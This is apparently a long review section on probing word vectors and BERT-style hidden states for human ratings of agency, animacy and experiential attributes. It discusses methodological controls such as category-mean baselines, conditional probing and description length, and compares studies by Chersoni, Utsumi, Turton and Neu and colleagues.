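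Choosing the layer by its test score can inflate that score even if the probe's weights never depend on the test words. Suppose 33 layers are equally good and their test scores vary independently with a standard deviation of .03. The best score will be about two standard deviations, or .06, too high. Probes on real layers make many of the same errors, so the inflation is usually smaller. Researchers should still use only the training words to choose the layer, λ and every other setting. Chersoni and colleagues chose the number of regression components on a split of the same 534 words that they used for testing. This probably did little harm, since any number between 30 and 50 gave nearly the same result.

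### Frequency and concreteness

A probe for agency might partly detect how common or how concrete a word is. Concreteness could matter a good deal in Binder and colleagues' list, which includes 99 abstract nouns as well as verbs and adjectives. It should matter less for VanArsdall and Blunt's nouns, which are all concrete.

The obvious test is to score a probe on the vectors, score another on frequency and concreteness alone, and subtract. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, show why this can mislead. Suppose that frequency and concreteness account for 30% of the variance in the ratings, and that the vectors account for a different 20%. Subtraction gives −.10, as if the vectors added nothing. Conditional probing instead gives the baseline information B to both probes:

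gain = R²(B and vector together) − R²(B alone)

In this example the gain is .50 − .30 = .20, the part that only the vectors supply. Hewitt and colleagues measure the gain in bits instead of R². In their study of part-of-speech tagging, subtracting a baseline of context-free word vectors gave .20 bits for ELMo's first layer and .16 for its second. Conditional probing gave .22 and .20, which halves the gap between the layers.

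In a ridge regression, the penalty should apply only to the vector's weights. If it also shrinks the weights of frequency and concreteness, the baseline will look weaker than it is, and the vectors' contribution will look larger.

### Profiles of words and rankings of attributes

Chersoni and colleagues predicted 65 ratings for each of 534 words. The per-word correlation compares the 65 predictions for one word with its 65 real ratings. The per-attribute correlation compares the predictions for one attribute, such as Human, with the real ratings across all 534 words. With random vectors, the average correlation was .20 per word and −.01 per attribute.

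Meaningless vectors can score .20 because attributes have different averages. Many of the words name visible objects and few name things with a taste, so Vision ratings are presumably higher on average than Taste ratings. A probe learns these averages from the training ratings even if the vectors are useless. Suppose that for every word it predicts 4 for Vision, 2 for Human and 0.5 for Taste. These predictions will resemble the profiles of many words, but they rate *physician* no higher than *pebble* on Human.

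Only the per-attribute correlation is relevant to whether agency is recoverable. For BERT's vectors it is .77, modestly below the per-word correlation of .82. But the per-word correlation should be compared with the score from predicting the average profile for every word, not with zero.

### A correlation of .80 from categories alone

None of the controls so far can show whether a probe does more than tell people, animals and objects apart. In the following invented example, each row stands for 100 words with the same goal rating on a scale from 1 to 7. The vectors encode only a word's category, so the best possible prediction is the category's average rating.

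| Category | Typical word | Rating | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | physician | 6.8 | 5.6 |
| People | waitress | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| People | baby | 4.4 | 5.6 |
| Animals | chimpanzee | 5.2 | 4.0 |
| Animals | chipmunk | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Animals | clam | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| Objects | ambulance | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| Objects | kettle | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Objects | pebble | 1.2 | 2.4 |

The variance of the ratings is the sum of the variance between categories and the variance within them. The category averages lie 1.6 above, 0 above and 1.6 below the overall mean of 4, so the variance between categories is (1.6² + 0² + 1.6²)/3 = 1.71. Within each category, the ratings lie 1.2 above, 0 above and 1.2 below the category's average, which gives (1.2² + 0² + 1.2²)/3 = 0.96. The predictions account for all of the first part and none of the second:

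R² = 1.71 / (1.71 + 0.96) = .64 and r = √.64 = .80

This is the correlation that Neu and colleagues found for goals. The invented probe cannot tell a physician from a baby or a chimpanzee from a clam, and yet it would pass the earlier controls. Shuffled ratings and random vectors would both score about 0, and the selectivity would be .80. (The example doesn't show that the real probe works like this, only that the correlation cannot rule it out.)

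The simplest way to detect the problem is to compare the probe with a category-mean baseline, which predicts each item's rating as the average for its category in the training words. In the example, the baseline's correlation is also .80, so the vectors add nothing beyond the category. If they also explained half of the variance within categories, R² would be .64 + .18 = .82 and the correlation would be .91. With real data, researchers can include the category in B in the formula for conditional probing and report the gain from adding the vectors.

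The baseline needs enough words in each category. Of the words in Binder and colleagues' list, 126 are living things and 130 are artefacts, but only five are abstract actions and five are states. Small categories are especially a problem in leave-one-out testing, because removing a highly rated word lowers the average of the remaining words. Within a category, the baseline's predictions are therefore perfectly negatively correlated with the ratings. With 300 words per category the effect is negligible. With one word per row in the table, the baseline would score only .54, and a probe with a correlation of .70 would seem to beat it comfortably.

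The categories must also be neither too broad nor too narrow. "Living thing" is too broad for goals because it would presumably group physicians with squirrels. A category like "political leaders" is so closely tied to goals that removing its average would remove much of the property itself. It makes sense to report results for at least two sets of categories.

A second control shuffles the ratings within categories. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), the outcome to be predicted was more common at early positions in a model's chain of reasoning than at later ones, so a probe could do well by detecting the position. The researchers shuffled the labels among items at the same position, and all 50 of their main probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones. For agency, one would shuffle the ratings of people among themselves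 and the ratings of animals among themselves, then retrain and test the probe. In the example, the score would remain .80, which would show that it comes from the categories.

The hardest test is to hold out a whole category. For example, a researcher can fit the probe to people and objects, then check whether it rates *chimpanzee* above *clam*. The researcher should measure the correlation among the animals separately from the average error, because the probe may order them correctly while rating all of them too high. Success would be good evidence that one direction orders both the familiar categories and the new one by goals, or by something closely related. Failure is harder to interpret, because writers may describe animals' goals in different words from people's, and the vectors may therefore encode the two along different directions.

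### Whether information is present or easy to extract

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object to the whole idea that a probe shows what information a representation contains. They measure information about a property T in a representation R by how much R reduces the uncertainty about T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

where H(T) is the uncertainty about T before one knows R, and H(T | R) is what remains afterwards. A model computes its vectors from a sentence S, and no computation can add information about T, so I(T; R) cannot exceed I(T; S). But two different sentences practically never get exactly the same vectors, so in principle one could recover the sentence from the vectors. I(T; R) therefore can't be smaller than I(T; S) either. The vectors contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does, and one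 knows this without training a probe.

The argument is even stronger for ratings of words. Every noun has its own GloVe vector, so a table that lists each vector with the noun's rating would recover the ratings perfectly. The table would work just as well if each noun had its own random vector, so in this sense random vectors contain as much information about goals as GloVe vectors do. But with GloVe vectors, unlike random ones, a simple rule fitted to some nouns also works for others.

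Pimentel and colleagues conclude that a researcher who wants to estimate information should use the most accurate probe available, however complex. They also criticise control tasks. The ideal solution to a control task is a look-up table of words and tags, so preferring high selectivity means preferring probes that are bad at memorising. They object that memorising words is part of knowing a language. They accept that information may be easier to extract from one representation than from another, and they urge others to define ease of extraction more precisely.

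One reply is to define information relative to a kind of probe. Hewitt and colleagues compare a document with an encrypted copy of it. Both contain the same information about the document's topic, but a reader without the key can use only the original. They therefore fix a family of probes in advance, such as all linear ones, and measure how much the best probe in that family can reduce uncertainty about the property being probed. On this view, probing should not aim to estimate mutual information. The term "linearly recoverable" follows this approach because it specifies the family of probes.

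Using the same family of probes throughout still leaves open which family to choose. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) found that very simple probes often perform worse with BERT than with one-hot vectors, which have a single 1 in a different position for each word. They consider this result nonsensical and recommend plotting accuracy against complexity for many probes. The problem does not arise when a probe predicts ratings for new words, because the position that stands for a new word was always 0 in training. Its weight therefore stays at 0, and the probe can only guess the mean.

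A failed linear probe does not show that a property is absent. Levy, Goldman and Tsarfaty (2023), in *Is Probing All You Need?*, used a method designed to erase gender stereotypes from BERT's vectors. The accuracy of a linear probe fell from 99.95% to 48.7%, about chance. But words with a stereotype still tended to have neighbours with the same stereotype. The correlation between a word's bias and that of its 100 nearest neighbours fell only from .638 to .601.

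### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, directly measure how easily a probe can extract labels from vectors. In their setup, Alice and Bob both have the vectors, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If a probe gives the correct label a probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits. A confident correct prediction therefore takes almost no bits, while a guess between two equally likely labels takes one.

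Bob does not have the trained probe, so the cost must include it somehow. In the online code, Alice sends the labels in blocks that end at items t₁, t₂ and so on up to t_S, the last item. With K possible labels, she sends the first block without a probe, at log₂ K bits per label. After each block, both of them train the same probe on all the labels sent so far, and Alice uses it to encode the next block. The total is

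L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1 | their vectors)

where pᵢ is the probability given by the probe trained on the first i blocks, and i runs from 1 to S − 1. A probe that needs few examples makes the later blocks cheap early on, so the code is short.

Suppose that Alice has 80 nouns labelled as having goals or not, and that the blocks end at nouns 10, 20, 40 and 80. The first ten labels cost one bit each. Suppose also that the probes trained on 10, 20 and 40 nouns give the correct labels in the next block probabilities of .7, .8 and .9:

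L = 10 + 10 × 0.515 + 20 × 0.322 + 40 × 0.152 = 27.7 bits

With other vectors, the probability might be .9 from the second block on, which would give a total of 20.6 bits. The final probes are equally good, but the second set of vectors makes the property easier to learn. With random labels, the probability would stay at about .5 and the total at about 80 bits.

Voita and Titov also use a variational code, which states the cost of the probe explicitly:

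L = KL(β‖α) − E[Σ log₂ p(label | vector)]

The first term is the code length needed to describe the probe's weights. It grows as their distribution after training, β, moves away from a distribution α fixed in advance. The second term is the expected code length of the labels when the weights are drawn from β.

Accuracy was misleading on ELMo's layer 0, where a neural probe scored 93.7% on the real part-of-speech tags and 96.3% on Hewitt and Liang's random tags. Both codes corrected this, because they were much shorter for the real tags. The variational code took 163 kilobits for the real tags and 267 for the random ones, and the online code took 173 and 302. Across ten probe designs, accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight, but the description length was always shorter for the real tags.

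The method is still used, for example in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), but its results depend on the researcher's choices. *Pareto Probing* argues that researchers can favour almost any probe through their choice of α. The online code avoids this problem but still depends on the type of probe and the size of the blocks.

For ratings instead of labels, the probe has to predict a distribution, such as a normal curve around its best guess. If the errors are normal, a probe with an R² of .64 uses ½ log₂(1/.36) = 0.74 fewer bits per word than guessing the mean, not counting the bits needed to learn the probe. Description length doesn't control for categories, though. A probe that only separates people from objects would be very easy to learn and would have a short code.

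### A protocol for agency ratings

A study that wants to claim that agency is linearly recoverable, and not merely a property that goes with it, could proceed in this order:

1. Choose one question, such as how far a thing has goals, and estimate the noise ceiling for all words together and for each category. Fix the categories and the main score before fitting anything, and make that score a per-attribute correlation or R².
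2. Divide the words into parts for testing, with forms such as *physician* and *physicians* in the same part. For words in sentences, keep all sentences with the same verb together, or run a control task with one random rating per verb.
3. Choose λ, the layer and the number of dimensions by cross-validation within each training set.
4. Score the category-mean baseline. Then add frequency and concreteness, then a static word vector, and finally the hidden state, and report the gain in R² at each step.
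5. Report the correlation within each category next to its own ceiling.
6. Repeat the entire analysis with ratings shuffled among all words, and again with ratings shuffled within categories.
7. Repeat it with random vectors of the same size and length as the real ones, and compare models at several equal numbers of dimensions.
8. Hold out each category in turn and check whether the probe still orders its words correctly.
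9. Inspect the words on which agency and its usual companions come apart, such as *tornado*, *ambulance* and *kitten*.
10. If the claim is that one model makes agency easier to extract than another, compare their description lengths as well.

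## How well word vectors predict the 65 experiential attributes

The attribute Human, which covers human-like intentions, plans or goals, is one of the easiest of Binder and colleagues' 65 attributes to predict from text. Turton, Vinson and Smith predicted it from BERT's hidden states with an R² of .90, compared with .47 for the attribute Slow, in *Deriving Contextualised Semantic Features from BERT (and Other Transformer Model) Embeddings* (2020). But a probe could presumably achieve much of that R² just by separating words for people from all other words. Whether it does more than that depends on why some attributes are easier to predict than others, and on whether probes recover properties or only categories.

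### Linear maps and neural networks

Utsumi (2018), in *A Neurobiologically Motivated Analysis of Distributional Semantic Models*, used three kinds of static word vector, each with 300 numbers. Besides GloVe, these were skip-gram, the version of word2vec that learns vectors by predicting a word's neighbours, and PPMI, a compressed table of pointwise mutual information without the negative values. Utsumi computed each kind from Wikipedia (1.89 billion words) and from COCA, a corpus of contemporary American English (0.56 billion). A linear map and a neural network with one hidden layer of 150 units then predicted the attributes, with leave-one-out testing on all 535 words. The mean Spearman correlations per attribute were:

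| Vectors | Corpus | Linear map | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip-gram | COCA | .598 | .634 |
| Skip-gram | Wikipedia | .549 | .576 |
| GloVe | COCA | .494 | .554 |
| GloVe | Wikipedia | .450 | .522 |
| PPMI | COCA | .454 | .440 |
| PPMI | Wikipedia | .429 | .483 |

The network predicted the attributes better than the linear map in five of the six comparisons, by .03 to .07. Perhaps the vectors contain some information about the attributes that a linear map cannot extract. It is at least as likely that the linear map was overfitted, because it had 300 weights per attribute and 534 training words, and Utsumi mentions no penalty on large weights.

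Later results favour the second explanation. Chersoni and colleagues used only a linear method, partial least squares with 30 components, and their mean correlations ranged from .69 to .77 for ten types of vector. Even the lowest of these is above the .634 of Utsumi's best network, so a hidden layer clearly isn't needed to predict the ratings that well. They suggest that the difference comes from the corpora, since theirs combined web pages and Wikipedia and had 3.9 billion words. Size alone can't be the reason, because Utsumi's vectors from COCA mostly did better than those from the much larger Wikipedia. The studies also counted different numbers of neighbouring words (ten on either side in Utsumi's, two in the models from Chersoni and colleagues that counted neighbours), so we can't tell how much of the improvement is due to the regression.

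Qiu, Hsu and Chersoni (2023), in *Collecting and Predicting Neurocognitive Norms for Mandarin Chinese*, also found no advantage for a nonlinear method. They translated the 535 words into Mandarin, replaced *banjo* with *erhu*, a Chinese string instrument, and collected 15 sets of ratings per word. With their best vectors, ridge regression reached a mean correlation of .49 per attribute and a random forest, which is nonlinear, only .36. (Their neural network scored .40, but its units passed on weighted sums unchanged, so it was a linear map as well.)

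The form of the vectors mattered far more than the choice of regression. Qiu and colleagues also tried PPMI without compression, which gives each word about 350,000 numbers, and the correlation fell to .03 when they used ridge regression. Chersoni and colleagues got correlations of .70 or more from PPMI vectors compressed to 300 numbers. The two studies used different languages and corpora, and Qiu and colleagues left the ridge penalty at its standard setting, which may not suit such long vectors. Still, compression can only discard information from the PPMI table, so it must have helped by making the information easier to extract.

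### Ten types of vector compared

In the next table, "neighbours" are the words within two positions of the target word, and "syntactic" means the model counted only words grammatically linked to it. "Typed" vectors also record the grammatical relation. FastText is a skip-gram model that builds vectors from pieces of words. Chersoni and colleagues measured explained variance on a single split, with a fifth of the words held out. They used leave-one-out testing for everything else.

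| Vectors | Explained variance | Mean correlation per attribute | Right word ranked first | Right word in top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPMI, neighbours | .50 | .70 | 14% | 57% |
| PPMI, syntactic | .54 | .72 | 14% | 61% |
| PPMI, typed | .48 | .71 | 10% | 54% |
| GloVe | .46 | .69 | 18% | 58% |
| Skip-gram, neighbours | .54 | .74 | 19% | 64% |
| Skip-gram, syntactic | .58 | .76 | 20% | 71% |
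| Skip-gram, typed | .59 | .77 | 23% | 74% |
| FastText | .55 | .75 | 20% | 70% |
| ELMo | .48 | .76 | 22% | 68% |
| BERT | .53 | .77 | 30% | 76% |
| Random numbers | −.73 | −.01 | 0% | 1% |

On average across the attributes, BERT did no better than the best static vectors. Chersoni and colleagues conjecture that the advantage of contextual models is that they track how a word's meaning changes from one sentence to the next, and that averaging a word's vectors over 1,000 sentences removes this advantage.

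Syntactic vectors have only a small advantage overall, but Human is one of the attributes for which Chersoni and colleagues highlight it. This would make sense if grammar carries information about agency. Unlike a count of neighbouring words, a syntactic vector distinguishes nouns that name the eater from nouns that name the food when they occur with *eat*. Nouns that are often the subject of verbs of deliberate action presumably name things with goals.

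The last two columns of the table come from a retrieval test. For each word, Chersoni and colleagues compared the 65 predicted ratings with the human ratings of all 534 words and ranked the words by similarity. With BERT, the right word came first 30% of the time.

A probe that detected only categories could not have achieved this accuracy. It would predict the same 65 ratings for every word in a category, so only one word per category could be the closest match to the prediction. Utsumi used 47 categories for these words, such as humans, tools and social events, so the probe would find at most 47 of the 534 words, or 9%. All ten types of vector beat this limit, though typed PPMI barely does. The top-ten results are weaker evidence, because the same probe could in principle place up to 88% of the words in the top ten.

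A probe that succeeds at retrieval may still fail to recover a given attribute within categories. It might tell a trumpet from a violin by loudness and a lemon from a lime by colour, but not predict how a physician and a baby differ in their goals.

### Easy and difficult attributes

How well an attribute is predicted depends much more on the attribute than on the model. When Turton and colleagues compared several language models, the variance of R² was .011 between attributes and .001 between models. Utsumi found the same with static vectors. He ranked the 65 attributes by prediction accuracy for each of 12 combinations of vectors, corpus and map, and the rankings correlated at .58 to .97.

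Binder and colleagues group the attributes into 14 domains. The Causal, Cognition and Social domains were among the best predicted in both Utsumi's study and Chersoni and colleagues' study. Within the Social domain, Chersoni and colleagues found Human and Communication the easiest to predict. Spatial and temporal attributes were among the hardest in both studies, although Landmark, Scene and Path did well compared with other spatial attributes. In the Mandarin study, the best-predicted domain was also called Cognition, but Qiu and colleagues include Human, Communication and Self in it, so the agreement is partly about agency as well as thought.

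An attribute can be hard to predict because text doesn't reflect it or because people disagree about it. People may disagree, for example, about how strongly a noun is associated with movement towards or away from oneself. The Mandarin data give a rough idea of how much disagreement may matter. English and Mandarin speakers' ratings of the same words had an average correlation per attribute of only .59. Chinese word vectors predicted the Mandarin ratings not much worse than the English speakers' ratings did, at .49. Differences in translation and culture also lower the .59, and with 15 raters per word, the Mandarin averages are noisier than the English ones.

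The studies disagree most about taste. It was the hardest domain to predict in Utsumi's study but one of the easiest in Chersoni and colleagues'. Turton and colleagues predicted taste with an R² of .93, higher than for the attribute Human. But in Chen and colleagues' 2026 Mandarin norms, sight and hearing were easier to predict than taste.

Part of the explanation may be that few words name things with a taste. Suppose a list contains 50 foods, with taste ratings spread evenly between 4.5 and 5.5, and 450 other words, with ratings between 0 and 0.5. A probe predicts 5 for every food and 0.25 for everything else. Its R² is .99, because nearly all the variance lies between foods and other words. Its Spearman correlation is only .52, because it gives the same prediction to all 450 other words, which make up most of the list. (If a probe gives one prediction to the share p of words with the highest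 ratings and a lower one to the rest, the correlation is √(3p(1 − p)).) This can help explain why Turton and colleagues, who report R², and Utsumi, who reports rank correlations, got such different results, but not why Chersoni and colleagues found high rank correlations. Their probes must also have ranked many of the other words roughly correctly.

The same arithmetic applies to the Human attribute. Ratings of human-like intentions are presumably high for people and close to 0 for tools, foods and colours, so a probe could reach a high R² without distinguishing one person from another. Even rank correlation is not a very demanding test for this attribute. If raters had put all 126 living things on the list above all the other words, a probe that gave one value to living things and another to the rest would have a rank correlation of .74.

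**Emotion.** In Utsumi's study, word vectors predicted the emotion attributes significantly better than taste and the spatial and temporal attributes, but not significantly better than any others. Utsumi concluded that people probably learn about emotion more from feeling it than from language. But Chersoni and colleagues report good correlations for emotion and conclude that text does shape the emotional content of words.

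Utsumi's findings and those of Chersoni and colleagues differ less than their conclusions do. Emotion ranked eighth of the 14 domains in Utsumi's study, which is hardly a failure. Chersoni and colleagues' correlations are higher in general, so a good score for emotion doesn't imply a better rank. The corpus may also explain some of the difference. Chersoni and colleagues found negative feelings easier to predict than positive ones, and they cite earlier reports that people express negative moods more often online. Their web pages may therefore have given the vectors more information about emotion than an encyclopedia could. But Utsumi's COCA corpus isn't an encyclopedia either, and emotion was no easier to predict from it relative to other attributes.

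The domain average also hides differences among its ten attributes. With the large version of BERT, for example, Turton and colleagues scored .82 for Unpleasant and .67 for Disgusted, so a claim that text does or doesn't carry emotion is too coarse.

Chersoni and colleagues report that their probes predicted the profiles of things best, those of actions less well and those of properties (such as physical ones) worst. These scores are correlations per word, so they partly measure how closely a word's ratings resemble the average profile. Since 434 of the 535 words are nouns, that average is largely a noun profile, and verbs would score lower even with vectors that carried no information. This effect can be large. In the Mandarin study, a random forest with random vectors reached .51 per word, compared with .66 for the best real vectors. The difference between nouns and verbs was also small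 in that study, though adjectives were still the hardest to predict.

### The effect of sentences

Turton and colleagues averaged each word's hidden states over 250 random sentences and predicted the attributes with neural networks, so their scores don't show that the attributes can be recovered linearly. The best single layer of the large BERT model reached a mean R² of .679. Numberbatch static vectors reached .646, but they draw on a hand-built network of concepts as well as on text.

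Choosing better sentences improved the predictions further. *Arm* can mean a limb or a weapon, and the people who rated it clearly had the limb in mind. Turton and colleagues picked ten sentences per word that matched the sense apparent from its ratings, which raised BERT's mean R² to .729, higher than with 250 random sentences. However, they chose the sentences using the ratings of every word, including the test words, so information about the test ratings could have got into the vectors. This probably made little difference for words with clearly separate senses.

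A separate experiment used ratings of words in context. People had rated property words (adjectives and similar words) on five senses, with each word paired with two different objects. For example, they rated *abrasive* 4.81 out of 5 for touch with *sandpaper* and 2.37 with *lava*. Turton and colleagues gave BERT each pair and predicted the ratings from its vector for the property word, with a mean R² of .729. When they averaged each word's vectors over its two objects, the mean R² fell to .607. The averaged vector is the same for both pairs, so the drop must come from losing information about the object.

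Most attributes were best predicted from BERT's later layers, but a group that seems to include Human, Face, Speech and Body was best predicted from the middle layers. Chersoni and colleagues used the output layer, which may therefore be an especially poor choice for predicting Human.

All these models date from 2018 or 2019, but Tikhomirova and Wulff's 2026 results on sentences and layers support the same conclusion for much larger models.

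### Properties or categories

In an older line of research, people list a word's properties instead of rating it on fixed questions. These lists are called feature norms. For a shrimp, people write that it is edible, is small and lives in water.

In *From distributional semantics to feature norms*, Făgărășan, Vecchi and Clark (2015) fitted a linear map from word vectors to norms with 541 nouns and 2,526 properties. They trained on 400 nouns and tested on 138. The right noun was among the 20 closest matches about half the time, but came first less than 4% of the time. The predictions for *jar* most resembled *bucket*, *strainer* and *pot*. The researchers call the mapping too coarse and note that almost a fifth of the properties never occurred in training.

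Their predictions for *seaweed* included an error about agency. Its closest matches were *shrimp*, *perch*, *trout* and *salmon*, and its top predicted properties included swimming as well as living in water. The map apparently grouped seaweed with other things found in the sea and so predicted that it shared their abilities.

In *How Well Do Distributional Models Capture Different Types of Semantic Knowledge?*, Rubinstein, Levi and colleagues (2015) used the same norms to compare categories directly with other properties. They trained linear classifiers for seven categories, such as being an animal or a weapon, and 13 attributes, such as being green, loud or dangerous. They scored each classifier by F-score, which combines the share of positive answers that are correct with the share of true cases found. Depending on the vectors, the average was .71 to .78 for categories and .31 to .37 for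 attributes. Answering "yes" for every noun would give about .14 for categories and .20 for attributes, so the gap isn't because the categories are more common.

Rubinstein and colleagues explain the gap by pointing out that members of a category share many properties. Animals have legs and mouths, make sounds and can die, and each of these facts shows up in text, whereas white things may have nothing in common but their colour. In the norms, a category had an average correlation of .62 with the five properties most similar to it, compared with only .32 for an attribute. A category can therefore be easy to recognise even if text signals each of its properties weakly.

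These results don't necessarily contradict the high scores for Colour in the studies of Binder's ratings, because the Colour attribute doesn't distinguish one colour from another. A probe can predict it without any information about yellow or brown. Utsumi makes this point about the ratings in general, and gives Human as another example. A high predicted Human rating shows that human-like intentions are prominent in a word's meaning, but not what those intentions are.

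Feature norms are incomplete because people list only the properties that come to mind. For example, they write that a falcon is a bird but not that it is an animal, so a classifier loses marks for calling it an animal. To address this, Sommerauer and Fokkens (2018), in *Firearms and Tigers are Dangerous, Kitchen Knives and Zebras are Not*, collected explicit judgements of whether a property applies, including for words that resemble the positive examples but lack the property.

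They also compared classifiers with a simpler method that averages the vectors of all words with a property and selects the words nearest to that average. Both methods should succeed if the property only marks a cluster of similar words, so if the classifiers do much better, the vectors probably contain something about the property beyond general similarity. On the crowdsourced examples alone, the classifiers scored .86 for being dangerous and the simpler method scored .61. The classifiers labelled a rhinoceros as dangerous but not a giraffe or a zebra. They also labelled cocaine and hepatitis C as dangerous, although most of the dangerous things in the data were weapons. The neural network labelled an imitation pistol as not dangerous.

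For being red, the classifiers scored .51 to .54. Sommerauer and Fokkens take the contrast with danger to indicate that vectors represent how things interact with the world better than how they look. The raw scores exaggerate this contrast, because most of the examples in the danger data are dangerous. A classifier that calls everything dangerous would score .76, while one that calls everything red would score .42. The trained classifiers beat these baselines by about .10 in both cases. They still did better on danger, because .10 is a larger share of the possible improvement from .76 than from .42. The rhinoceros and giraffe examples are better evidence for the contrast than either score.

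The comparison shows that linear classifiers can separate members of the same category by what they do to others, which a category-mean baseline could not do. Being dangerous is different from having agency, though, since cocaine is dangerous but has no goals.

### Why social and causal attributes might do better

Chersoni and colleagues and Utsumi offer similar explanations for why word vectors predict cognitive, social and causal attributes well. These attributes are especially important for abstract words such as *justice*. People cannot see or touch justice, so they must learn what it is largely from language, and language must therefore contain the information. But people learn the feel of sandpaper by touching it, and writers have little reason to describe it. This fits Sommerauer and Fokkens's hypothesis that what a thing does affects which verbs appear around it, while its colour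 often goes unmentioned.

The scores for individual attributes support this account much less than the averages for domains. Cognition is a domain with a single attribute and Causal has two, while Vision has 15, including very difficult ones like Dark and Slow. These are Turton and colleagues' scores for the large BERT with the chosen sentences:

| Social, causal or cognitive | R² | Sensory | R² |
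|---|---|---|---|
| Human | .90 | Taste | .93 |
| Cognition | .83 | Biomotion | .88 |
| Consequential | .82 | Shape | .86 |
| Caused | .80 | Colour | .82 |
| Social | .78 | Temperature | .67 |
| Communication | .76 | Slow | .47 |

Word vectors predict Taste, Biomotion and Shape more accurately than Social and Caused. Utsumi likewise found that word vectors predicted Vision, Shape and Texture as accurately as they predicted the abstract attributes.

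The results for different kinds of words also fit the account poorly. If text were the main source of abstract meaning, abstract words should be the easiest to predict. In Utsumi's study, the probes did well on mental and social actions but badly on many other abstract words, while musical instruments, foods and vehicles were among the better categories. Utsumi suggests that the word list may have too few verbs and adjectives for the probes to learn from.

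What people learn from language is also not cleanly separate from what they learn through their senses, because words for concrete things connect the two. *Love* often appears near *kiss*, and a kiss is something people can see and feel. Utsumi (2022) tested this idea in *A test of indirect grounding of abstract concepts using multimodal distributional semantics* by adding visual information to word vectors. For an abstract word, this information came either from images of the abstract concept or from the visual vectors of related concrete words. Using the related concrete words predicted people's ratings of abstract words significantly better. Text can therefore carry sensory information indirectly, through which words appear near each other.

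Rubinstein and colleagues' explanation of why categories are easy to predict covers more of these results. Foods share recipes, shops and meals as well as a taste, and animals share movement, bodies and habitats. On this account, Taste and Biomotion are easy to predict because they go with large groups of words that text separates in many ways, while Slow is hard because snails, queues and glaciers have little else in common. Human would score high because people have many things in common, such as faces, speech, jobs and families. Having intentions is only one of these, and the R² of .90 would be nearly as high if text contained no specific information about intentions.

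## Agency and animacy of the things nouns name

VanArsdall and Blunt's ratings of 1,200 nouns measure agency more specifically than the attribute Human does, because raters judged goals separately from life, thought and movement. Researchers have tried to recover such ratings with property axes, which they build either from a few chosen words or from the ratings themselves.

### Axes from seed words

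Instead of subtracting one word's vector from another's, researchers often choose several words, called seeds, for each end of the scale. For size, these might be *large*, *big* and *huge* at one end and *small*, *little* and *tiny* at the other. Three words at each end give nine differences between the vector p of a high word and the vector n of a low word. The axis is their average, which equals the difference between the two mean vectors:

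f = (1/9) · Σᵢ Σⱼ (pᵢ − nⱼ) = mean(p) − mean(n)

The projection of *horse* onto f then estimates how large people think horses are.

In *Semantic projection*, Grand, Blank and colleagues (2018) tested this method on nine categories, including animals, professions, sports and mythological creatures, most of them with 50 words. They paired the categories with 17 features such as size, danger and intelligence, and kept 52 pairings that made sense and on which people agreed at least a little. They dropped cities by temperature, for example, because the raters' answers hardly correlated. For each pairing, 25 people placed every word in the category on a slider from 0 to 100, with the seed words describing its two ends. In the published version, *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features* (2022), they conclude that the method recovers human judgements across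 a range of categories and properties.

This design would suit agency well because every comparison stays within one category. But the 17 features don't include animacy or having goals. Intelligence is probably the closest feature.

The result depends heavily on the seeds. Grand and colleagues compared each of the nine difference vectors with the average of the other eight and found a mean cosine similarity of only .53. *Big* minus *small* and *huge* minus *tiny* therefore share part of their direction, but much of each is specific to its two words. Neu and colleagues add that researchers have no agreed way of choosing seeds, and that word frequency and the researchers' own cultural assumptions can affect the axis.

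Having goals would be an especially hard property to measure with this method. The natural opposite of *purposeful* is *aimless*, but writers use *aimless* mostly for people and their activities, and hardly ever for pebbles. An axis between the two words might therefore order people by determination but place pebbles arbitrarily.

### Axes fitted to ratings

Erk and Apidianaki combined seeds with human ratings in 2024. As Neu and colleagues describe the method, it penalises an axis both for placing training words away from their ratings and for straying from the seed axis. Neu and colleagues call this a pointwise fit, because it tries to match each rating. Their own method, which they introduced in *Rating-based property axes* in the 2026 *Proceedings of the Society for Computation in Linguistics*, needs no seeds and tries only to get the order right. If people rate noun b above noun a, and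 p(a) and p(b) are the nouns' positions on the axis, the loss is

J = Σ max(0, d − [p(b) − p(a)])

The sum runs over a sample of 300 pairs, and d is a margin of a fifth of a standard deviation. Suppose d is 0.4 and people rate *physician* above *chipmunk*. If *physician* scores 1.0 on the axis and *chipmunk* scores 0.9, the pair adds 0.4 − (1.0 − 0.9) = 0.3 to the loss. If *physician* scores at least 0.4 higher than *chipmunk*, the pair adds nothing.

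Neu and colleagues first compared the methods on Grand and colleagues' ratings, using five-fold cross-validation and GloVe vectors. They counted how often an axis put two test words in the right order, which guessing would do half the time. Seed axes succeeded for 63% of pairs and both kinds of fitted axis for 70%. If predictions and ratings are roughly normally distributed, a share P of correctly ordered pairs corresponds to a correlation of

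r = sin(π(P − ½))

which gives about .39 for the seed axes and .6 for the fitted ones. The fitted axes did this with at most 40 rated words per category to learn from.

The ranking fit was trained on 960 of VanArsdall and Blunt's nouns at a time. Its predictions for the remaining nouns correlated with people's ratings at .79 for being alive, .80 for each of reproduction, likeness to a person and goals, and .74 for movement. For goals, it put 80% of pairs in the right order, compared with 70% for Grand and colleagues' features, but the whole list contains many easy pairs, such as *president* and *pebble*, that a test within categories leaves out.

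Thought appears to be an exception. The tables give a correlation of .02 for the ranking fit and .81 for the pointwise fit, and Neu and colleagues describe thought as an exception in their text as well. But the two figures have almost certainly changed places. The paper gives an average correlation of .789 for the ranking fit, which is what the six scales yield if thought scored .81. With .02 it would be .66. The pointwise average of .05 likewise requires the .02. (The rows for the two composite scales, mental and physical animacy, are identical in both tables, so at least one set of those figures is probably a copying error too.)

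Five of the six correlations, including thought at .81, lie between .79 and .81. We would expect such uniform scores if all six axes recovered much the same thing, a general animacy that the six ratings share. The scores don't prove this, since six distinct properties could also happen to be equally easy to predict.

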